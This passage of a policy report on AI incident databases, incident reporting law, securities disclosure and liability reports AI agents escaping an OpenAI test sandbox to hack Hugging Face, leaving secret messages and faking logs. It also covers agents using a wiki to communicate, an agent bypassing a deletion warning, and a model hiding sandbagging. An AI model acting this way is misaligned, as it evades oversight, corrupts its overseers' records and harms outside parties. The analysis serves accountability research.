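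The coders also had to decide how to code incidents when nobody knew whether harm had occurred. When a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case, that the advice was wrong and the owner suffered significant harm. Under a stricter rule, they would have recorded no harm.

In an earlier analysis of 639 incidents, Velázquez and colleagues found that AI mostly harmed its users, and mostly without malice. Li and colleagues found the opposite on both points. They attribute the difference to generative AI, which makes it easy to harm third parties, and that probably explains much of it. But Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents, so some of the difference could come from the method.

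Who counts as a system's deployer depends on the definition. When hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, the AIID listed both Meta and the hackers as "deployers". Allmendinger and colleagues follow the EU AI Act's definition, which excludes people who use AI privately. Their two AI coders agreed less often about deployers (0.66 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90).

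### One Grok failure, coded twice

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, such as one about a baseball player's statistics. The AI Incident Database's *Grok Chatbot Reportedly Inserted Content About South Africa and 'White Genocide'* records this as one incident with 22 reports. Software classified the incident using categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository. The right-hand column of the table applies Li and colleagues' rules to the same event.

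| | MIT categories in the AIID | Li and colleagues' rules |
|---|---|---|
| Main label | False or misleading information | Failure to comply with contextual norms |
| What the label describes | The kind of harm | What went wrong |
| Cause | A human | The system's development and evaluation |
| Intent | Intentional | No separate field |
| Number of labels | One | As many as apply |

The incident counts as deliberately caused by a person under the first scheme, and as a chatbot failing to do what its users expected under the second. A coder who thought an employee had used Grok to spread disinformation could also add the label "malicious use", and the incident would then count under both development and use. So the same incident can add to the total for human wrongdoing, faulty systems, or both.

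The AIID's labels "human" and "intentional" match xAI's explanation. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that the company blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a user's question. Ten of the 22 headlines attached to the AIID record mention an unauthorised change, an employee or tampering. The MIT categories are based on who is *presented* as the main cause, so a company's explanation can reach the database through the press even if nobody has checked it.

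xAI may well have been right about the modification. But its explanation left open why somebody could change the instructions of a public chatbot at 3:15 in the morning without anyone else approving it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company also didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

### xAI's later explanations

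In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. This time xAI attributed the posts to faulty instructions. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced the company's statement, which quotes the lines it blamed. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said it had found these lines by experimenting with the instructions.

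This explanation was more useful than the one in May because other developers could learn from it, but it still made the failure sound more accidental than it was. The fact-checker PolitiFact pointed out that Elon Musk had been promising for weeks to overhaul Grok, and that just before the incident xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI wanted a more provocative chatbot, though presumably not one that praised Hitler.

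The AI Incident Database groups 34 reports of Grok's antisemitic posts into one record and classifies it as exposure to toxic content. The OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025) lists psychological harm and harm to human rights, reputations and the public interest. None of these labels describes what caused the posts.

In both May and July, somebody changed Grok's instructions and the chatbot then publicly posted inflammatory material about race. The AIID's automatic labels put the May case under misinformation and the July case under toxicity, so someone searching by label for companies that change a chatbot's instructions without enough checks could easily miss the connection. Human editors did link the May record to the July one as a similar incident.

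The explanations for Grok's undressing images in January 2026 shifted from faults in the system to the conduct of its users. The Guardian's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI generates images of ‘minors in minimal clothing’* (2026) reported that Grok's account first attributed the images to lapses in safeguards. That is weak evidence of what xAI had found, since a chatbot can generate an apology without any information about what went wrong. Musk then announced sanctions against the people who had made the images. According to a timeline by Futurism (2026), X announced technical measures against such images a day before Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued over deepfakes of her. xAI countersued, alleging that she had broken the terms of service. xAI was therefore blaming users while X changed the product as if the system had also been at fault.

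The OECD monitor's automated notes on *Grok AI Image Editing Sparks Global Outcry Over Non-Consensual Sexualized Images* (2026) attribute the harm to misuse and to the platform's failure to prevent it. Its notes on another entry, *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Triggers Global Backlash* (2026), describe a malfunction or a failure in safeguards. The title of the AIID record says that Grok reportedly generated and distributed the images, and doesn't mention users.

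Blaming users did not keep the affair out of either database, because both accept misuse as well as malfunction. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat misuse, failure and security as overlapping views of an incident. They also warn that an institution may be a good source on what it did but still protect itself on the question of responsibility. For a public scandal, the first label seems to affect how a database describes the failure more than whether it is recorded. But if staff call an internal failure a bug and close the ticket, journalists may never hear of it, and these databases have no other source for it.

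### Why a quiet decade proves little

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is *p* each year, independent of other years. The chance of *n* years without one is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, the chance of ten years without one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

| True chance per year | Chance of ten years with no event |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% |

A 1% annual risk adds up to almost 10% over a decade, a little less than the risk of human extinction that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic described. So even if he is roughly right, incident databases will most likely record no such catastrophe in the next ten years.

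An empty record also barely helps to tell a serious risk from a much smaller one. Someone who starts out thinking that annual risks of 1% and 0.1% are equally likely, and then sees ten years without a catastrophe, should lower the probability of the higher figure only from 50% to 48%. If the true risk were 1% a year, it would take about 300 years for the chance of having seen no catastrophe to fall below 5%. These figures assume that the risk stays constant. AI systems change so quickly that we would learn even less about stronger models from ten safe years with weaker ones.

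Thousands of smaller incidents don't solve this problem by themselves. If the number of deepfake scams doubles, the chance that people lose control of an AI system may not have changed.

### What small incidents can reveal

Small incidents can still help in estimating the risk of large ones if they share a cause. A catastrophe may need several things to go wrong in sequence, and some of these may happen often enough to count. Suppose agents do a million jobs a year, they try to get around a restriction in one job out of a thousand, and a monitor misses one attempt in a hundred. The agents would make 1,000 attempts a year, and the monitor would miss 10. A company could estimate both rates, and see whether they were rising, long before any attempt did serious damage.

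The calculation is wrong if the two rates are connected. An agent that is good at getting around restrictions may also be good at hiding it. If the monitor missed half of the attempts instead of one in a hundred, 500 a year would go unnoticed. This worry seems realistic because, in the Astra tests, the model misbehaved less often than its predecessor but was better at hiding sandbagging when told to.

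To use precursors this way, a company would have to record the attempts that its monitor stopped. The AIID leaves out most such attempts because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The company would also need to know how many jobs the agents did in total, because 1,000 attempts in a million jobs is a much lower rate than 1,000 in ten thousand. News reports almost never include that total.

Investigators also need to know how each event happened. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping records of what an agent did, how its task or permissions changed, and who approved the changes. In the hospital case, "data loss" would accurately describe the deleted folder but leave out that the agent worked around a warning, which is the important detail for anyone worried about loss of control. Automated monitoring won't capture every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud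 services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Companies may not want to share records that make them look careless. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses when reports should be voluntary, whether to include near misses, and how to make sure people learn from the reports. In 2022, McGregor and colleagues suggested encouraging disclosure by creating a category for reports that don't yet count as incidents and waiving regulatory penalties for companies that use it. A company could then disclose an event first and argue about the label later.

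## Which AI risks and incidents must companies report?

Incident databases get their information about AI failures mostly from the press. Laws that make companies report their own failures could reveal ones the press misses, but were rare until recently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that, in July 2025, only China and the EU had rules requiring incident reports about general-purpose AI.

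California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws of their own. Under these laws and the EU's, whether a company must report a failure depends mostly on whether somebody got hurt, not on whether the company calls it a bug or misuse. US securities law, by contrast, requires listed companies to warn investors about risks before anything happens, but only if the risks matter to investors.

### California, New York and Illinois

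California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Analysts for the California Assembly put its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the statute also counts serious injuries. The law requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three kinds of incident that involve actual harm:

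- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.

A company must also report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

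If someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model but had not yet injured anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft under this law. Legislators chose this limit through an amendment that, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, narrowed some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The analysis also lists an amendment that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

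Companies have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours in urgent cases, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The California Legislature requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The company therefore has to classify the event before reporting it to the state.

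The state can also learn about a danger before an incident. Large developers must send it confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Companies must also publish their own safety frameworks, which can create further obligations. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control.

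*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law. New York gives companies less time to report an incident, 72 hours, according to FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*.

### The European Union

Under the EU AI Act, an AI incident or malfunction counts as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to even one death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025).

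Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains that the Act has separate reporting duties for two groups of companies. Article 73 covers AI systems in uses the Act considers high-risk. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, as the Act defines it, and requires their providers to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

The voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. Signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that they must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure even if they only reasonably suspect that the model was responsible.

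Signatories must also assess the code's four systemic risks, which include loss of control, but an event that falls into one of these categories is not automatically a serious incident. A company may therefore have to test for loss of control but have no clear duty to report a case that hurts nobody.

The American and European rules would treat some hypothetical events quite differently:

| Event | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
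|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt | No report | Probably a report, as a cybersecurity breach |
| A criminal uses a model's advice to kill one person | Probably no report | Possibly a report, if the model contributed to the death |
| An agent deletes allergy records and a patient nearly dies | A report only if this is "loss of control" | Probably a report, as serious harm to health |
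| A technician restores the records in time | No report | Probably no report |
| Agents escape from a test and do no measurable damage | A report only if they deceived the developer and catastrophic risk rose | Unclear |

In California, a developer that filed the deletion of the allergy records as an ordinary bug would see no reason to report the patient's injury, while one that called it loss of control would have to report it within 15 days. In the EU, the duty to report would depend more on the injury than on the label.

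### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had turned off filters that normally block hacking and kept the models in an isolated environment. The models escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test, though nobody had told them to attack another company.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and informed the police before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack. The intruder had gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days after the disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of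 Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI (2026) announced this under the heading "Security" and called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". The company said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and that it needed to strengthen their alignment and its own monitoring. The description is fair, but Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same things, people would probably call them cyber-espionage, and that they could lead to an indictment or sanctions (*How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*).

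Nobody died or was physically injured, so in California only the clause on deception could have required a report. In July, Arnold and Llerena went through the clause's conditions and thought it uncertain whether each was met.

They pointed out that the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. More evidence came in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their investigation. The agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. About 1,200 agents found the message board they used, and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs looks much more like deceiving the developer than anything the public knew about in July.

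The deception must also occur outside a test designed to elicit it. KQED read this as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read this exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking on set tasks, not an attack on a real company. The statute's wording supports their reading, since it excludes only tests designed to elicit "this behavior".

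They thought the remaining condition, that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to meet because the damage was so far below 50 deaths or $1 billion. They may have conceded too much, since the condition concerns what the deception reveals about future risk. OpenAI itself wrote that the incident implied its models' hacking abilities "do apply in real-world settings". A regulator could reasonably treat this as evidence of higher risk, though it would need details that only OpenAI had. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a report only after companies and officials know how serious an event is, which is what the report would tell them.

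On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. METR and Redwood had not yet published their findings, although he may have known things the public did not. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company" reportable. Officials, like OpenAI, were thus calling the hack a cybersecurity incident. But this label mattered less than the fact that no one was injured, because loss of control must also cause death or bodily injury before a company has to report it.

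Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, his earlier and stricter bill, would have covered the break-in. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Wiener has an obvious interest in making this claim, and nobody can test it. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. An event can also lead to a lawsuit without being reportable. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

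Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had a duty to report in Europe. According to The Next Web, Article 55 applies once a company has placed a model on the market. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal prototype it never meant to release. This defence looks weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved and which OpenAI did not describe as pre-release. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the incident was reportable but that similar ones in future may not be. If the Act covers such incidents only when a released model is involved, it will miss some of the most capable models, which companies use internally first.

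### Reports filed so far

The public does not know how many critical safety incidents companies have reported to California, because the reports are exempt from public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an annual summary, but the first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but little about how they happened. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

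More is known about reports in Europe, mostly because journalists asked about them. Bastians and Herbosch write that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that a Commission spokesman confirmed in September that OpenAI had also submitted a report about a German website. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company had filed no formal report about the "RubyGems" incident, though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv also noted that the Act doesn't make clear how severe an incident has to be to require a report.

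The German case is the better test of the rules because it did little visible damage. That spring, OpenAI's agents took over a disused wiki and made about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and on 5 September OpenAI confirmed it and called it a case of misalignment. The Next Web points out that the code of practice sets no obvious deadline for reporting a model that does something nobody intended but causes no concrete harm. The Commission would not say when OpenAI sent its report, so outsiders can't tell whether it came "without undue delay".

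Companies now have more reason to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission has also tried to make reporting less risky by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm network act legal.

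Companies have voluntarily disclosed most of the public evidence so far, including accounts of similar break-ins by agents from Anthropic and Meta. But when disclosure is voluntary, a company can choose what outsiders examine. METR and Redwood could investigate only an 18-day period at OpenAI, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer and co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and elsewhere, calls SB 53 a "critical first step" but says California still has to make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents.

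### What listed companies tell investors

Companies whose shares trade in the United States have long had to describe their material risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. By 2025, 72% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk, up from 12% in 2023.

Allmendinger and colleagues, whose merged database of 9,001 incidents came up earlier, tested whether these warnings matched the harm that followed. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and used language models to assign each incident, and each passage that warned of harm from AI, to one of the 24 risk types in the MIT AI Risk Repository. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, the main model's labels closely matched a human coder's (0.92 and 0.89 out of 1).

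For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the event and whether it did so afterwards. In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned investors about that type of risk in its previous filing and did so again in its next one. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet did not disclose that type of risk in either filing.

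Only 2,230 of the 9,001 incidents involved a company that files with the SEC, and in 1,901 of those the company had suitable filings from before and after the incident.

| Outcome | Disclosed before? | Disclosed after? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 | 44.5% |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 | 5.2% |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 | 0.4% |
| Missed | No | No | 950 | 50.0% |

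Filings disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, which include errors, unreliable behaviour and security flaws. They did so for only 2% of "social system harms", such as disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable news, and concentration of power. These harms overlap with what Bengio and colleagues call systemic risks.

Disclosure has improved quickly overall, but barely for social system harms. The share of all incidents that companies missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For social system harms, the share was 99% before 2024 and has been 96% since. Disclosure also varied by company. Tesla, which had long warned about crashes involving its driver-assistance features, had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, compared with 41% at Meta.

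After 88% of the covered incidents, the company left the passage unchanged or revised it without adding anything about the risk. The company reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases. The law may not encourage companies to disclose more. Investors can't sue over a pure omission under the main anti-fraud rule, although the SEC can still enforce its disclosure requirements. But a company that calls a risk hypothetical after it has occurred may mislead investors.

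### How far the filings study can be trusted

Most malicious-use incidents drop out when incidents are matched to company filings. Malicious use accounts for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 that the researchers could compare with filings. For 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious-use incidents, the records name no company that provided or deployed the AI. A news story about a deepfake scam, for example, may identify the victim and the fraudster but not the software, so no company's filings can be checked. System safety incidents rise from 13% of all incidents to 30% of those compared. The overall finding that companies miss half of incidents therefore describes a very different mix of harms from the one in the databases.

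Some of the difference between system failures and social system harms could be due to chance, because a company that lists many risks will match many incidents whatever they are. To check this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year 1,000 times. In the shuffled data, companies had disclosed the risk beforehand for 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms. The real figures were 62% and 1%. Chance could therefore account for most of the coverage of system failures, but not for how rarely companies had disclosed social system harms. Among the 13 companies that had incidents of both kinds, the gap was still 52 percentage points.

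The share of missed incidents stayed between 47% and 52% however the researchers dated the events, and barely changed when they also counted companies that supplied a model used in someone else's product. In a sample of 94 covered incidents, two AI coders each judged that the filing described the harm in 89. But nearly half of these matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI, such as Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed", and counting such a sentence as disclosure is generous to the companies.

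The result is more sensitive to how finely the researchers sorted the risks:

| Level at which an incident and a filing must match | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 risk types | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| 7 broad categories | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any harm from AI | 26% | 20% | 33% |

When risks are sorted into seven categories, a warning that a chatbot may give wrong answers counts as disclosing damage to the news media. The researchers reasonably consider that too loose and prefer the 24 types. The 2% figure therefore depends partly on how they divided risks into types, but companies disclose social harms less often than system failures at every level of categorization.

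The study covers listed companies and recorded harms, not catastrophes that have not happened. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, but it was excluded because it was private. Anthropic was excluded for the same reason, and published its prospectus after the data ended. The databases also over-represent large companies that the English-language press covers. The researchers had data on what companies disclosed but not on what incidents cost them, so they can't tell whether an undisclosed incident cost too little to matter to investors or should have been disclosed.

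The study's category for cyberattacks and weapons comes closest to catastrophic risk. One company disclosed a risk in this category at the end of 2022, and 45% did by the third quarter of 2026. Companies can evidently start disclosing a serious risk quickly, although many of these warnings may concern attacks on the company itself.

### Should filings serve investors alone?

Under the SEC's standard, *financial materiality*, a risk belongs in a filing if it matters to investors. Under *impact materiality*, a company would disclose serious harm it may do to other people, even if the harm never costs the company anything. The EU's sustainability reporting standards use *double materiality*, which requires both, but none of their ten topics is specifically about AI.

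There is a good case for limiting SEC filings to what matters to investors. The SEC exists to protect them, and a filing that tried to cover every harm to society would be long and hard to use. Other laws protect the public. Serious harm to the public may also become financially material, because it can lead to fines, lawsuits and lost customers.

Allmendinger and colleagues' results partly support this last argument. Companies disclosed discrimination and privacy risks more often than social system harms. People who suffer discrimination or lose their privacy can complain or seek compensation, but no particular person can sue over a less reliable news supply. Companies also missed 42% of fraud and manipulation incidents, and the researchers suggest that this is partly because US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

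Allmendinger and colleagues favour wider disclosure, and point out that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. The evidence for AI is weaker. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot and Cruise recalled its self-driving cars, but they acknowledge that these changes followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press. They also suggest a way to widen disclosure without changing the SEC's standard. If authorities fined companies for harm to the public, the harm would become a financial risk that companies would have to disclose.

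Fines would help with ordinary harms but less with catastrophic ones, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a company is worth $1 trillion, a disaster that costs the world $1 trillion and one that costs $20 trillion could both wipe out its shareholders. Investors therefore have good reason to ask how likely such a disaster is, but much less reason to care how far the damage would exceed the value of their shares. A filing written only for investors can mention catastrophe, as Anthropic's prospectus did, without giving the public any idea of how large it could be.

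A safety regulator could fill this gap instead of the SEC by publishing what companies know about the danger to people other than investors. SEC filings could then stay short and serve investors. But California keeps its incident reports and internal risk summaries confidential, and in Europe companies report serious incidents to the authorities, not the public. The argument for investor-only filings depends on another public record of those harms, which doesn't yet exist.

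## How does the label change who is legally liable?

A company may have to pay for an accident even if it doesn't have to report it. Victims usually sue under tort law, the part of civil law that makes people compensate those they wrongfully injure. In court, lawyers can use the label to argue over who should pay. Proving a defect gives the victim a claim against the maker, while proving misuse can shift some or all of the blame to the user.

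Suppose the penicillin in the hospital case causes the patient lasting harm, and the patient sues both the hospital and the company that sells the agent.

### What the patient has to prove

Negligence is the most general claim. The patient has to show that a defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a real injury by that failure. The injury is easy to prove. It is harder to prove that a reasonable developer would have made the agent ask before it deleted a large folder. The best evidence is probably in the developer's test results and internal messages, which the patient has never seen.

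To prove causation, the patient must show that the injury would not have happened without the failure. The failure must also be a "proximate" cause, meaning it is connected closely enough to the injury that holding the defendant responsible is fair. The company might argue that the hospital broke that connection by keeping no usable backup. Under comparative fault rules, juries in many American states can also divide the damages according to each party's share of the fault.

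Under strict liability, the patient would not have to prove carelessness. In an example from Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, a neighbour's dog gets through a fence and damages a car, and the neighbour has to pay however good the fence was. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), American courts have applied strict liability to defective products since the mid-twentieth century because injured people struggled to prove what a manufacturer had done wrong.

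A product can be defective because of a manufacturing error in one item, an unsafe design, or inadequate warnings. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School points out that a model's bad behaviour usually comes from the design, since every customer gets the same model. Courts often judge a design by asking whether a safer one was worth its cost. That is close to asking whether the designer was careless, so "strict" product liability is less strict for AI than it sounds.

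Makers must also allow for foreseeable misuse. People stand on chairs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective even if it is labelled for sitting. A maker has a much better defence if nobody could have expected the misuse.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had spent months talking to characters on the company's app, Character.AI. The company argued that the app was a service, so product liability did not apply, and that the chatbot's words were protected speech.

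In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. Earlier courts had disagreed about whether software is a product. A California court had found Facebook more like a service, while a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product in a case where it allegedly distracted a rideshare driver and caused a crash. Courts had generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, even when a video game allegedly inspired a killing.

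Conway held that Character.AI was a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as the failure to check users' ages and the decision to give characters human mannerisms, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within the app. She also wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

This distinction could matter for catastrophic misuse. If a chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent, a victim relying on Conway's reasoning would do better to base a claim on a missing safeguard than on the answer, since the answer is a set of words. The victim would then need evidence about safeguards, including which ones the company had tested and rejected.

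The order is weak authority, though. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, because nobody had yet tested the evidence. The parties then settled on confidential terms, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the order. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's law blog, warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

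### OpenAI blames the user

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and their claims include wrongful death, product liability and negligence.

OpenAI answered in November that the harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as Futurism reported. It also argued that he had broken its terms of service. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that he had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025).

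OpenAI's list combines several defences. "Unauthorized" refers to the contract, and a company can make almost any use unauthorized by adding a line to its terms. "Unforeseeable" matters more in tort law but is harder to prove. By the spring of 2025 OpenAI was testing how its models answered people who asked about suicide, so it can't easily claim that it never expected that use.

Still, misuse can be a fair defence. A developer may add every reasonable safeguard and a determined user may still get past them, and holding developers liable for everything their customers do would discourage useful products. Ramakrishnan considers a developer who fails to install readily available monitoring that would have detected a user's distress. Courts might make such claims hard to win, Ramakrishnan writes, but should not rule them out.

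When Ramakrishnan's article appeared in 2026, the Raine case had not settled how far a chatbot's maker can blame its user, and the article still describes the family's charges as allegations. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints around the same time (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Two days after the states sued, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three negligence suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. With so many cases, some court will probably have to decide the question.

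### When the system acted by itself

A company might say that its system was neither misused nor badly built, but did something unexpected. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares AI to a dog, which can hurt people but, as a legal object, can't owe them damages. If the owner and the maker both escape liability, the victim gets no compensation.

Air Canada tried a version of this defence after its chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A British Columbia tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recounted the case and found no defendant who had won with this defence.

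Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In the hospital case, neither the hospital nor the developer could use that defence.

The ban stops a company from arguing that an AI agent acted autonomously and is therefore responsible, but the company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Much the same evidence might support both arguments. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that the bill might stop companies from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Legislators amended it in September 2025, and the final text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that other people were at fault. Plaintiffs still have to prove every part of their case.

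California's lawsuit over the break-in at Hugging Face may show how much difference the ban makes. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, so it would have trouble arguing that hacking was unforeseeable. It could more plausibly argue that it didn't foresee that the models would escape the test.

Legal scholars disagree about how to close the remaining gap. *Acting with AI* (2026) would keep ordinary product liability for systems that work like bounded tools. Where a person and an agent share control of a long task, it would consider how they shared that control, including whether the person knew enough to exercise meaningful judgment. The hospital's administrator had gone home, so under this approach the developer might dispute who gave the agent so much authority.

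Ramakrishnan prefers to adapt negligence. If a model behaves in a way that closely resembles a serious human wrong, or clearly falls short of what people may expect of it, the malfunction itself should be enough evidence of carelessness for a jury to hear the case. Courts already reason this way about some accidents, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window and injures a passer-by, the passer-by doesn't have to show who let go of it. A judge could go further and make the developer prove that it took reasonable care.

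This idea may have influence beyond one article. Judges often consult the American Law Institute's summaries of the law, and Ramakrishnan is one of the two people drafting the institute's project on AI liability, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would address the question more directly by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A developer's statement that it didn't intend the action would then help the victim's case. The draft had one Republican backer in early December and was a long way from becoming law. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability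 proposal*.

### Harm that nobody can sue over

Tort law works best when an identifiable person suffers an identifiable injury. Plaintiffs in American federal courts need "standing", which requires a concrete injury of their own, so damage to the news supply seldom gives anyone grounds to sue.

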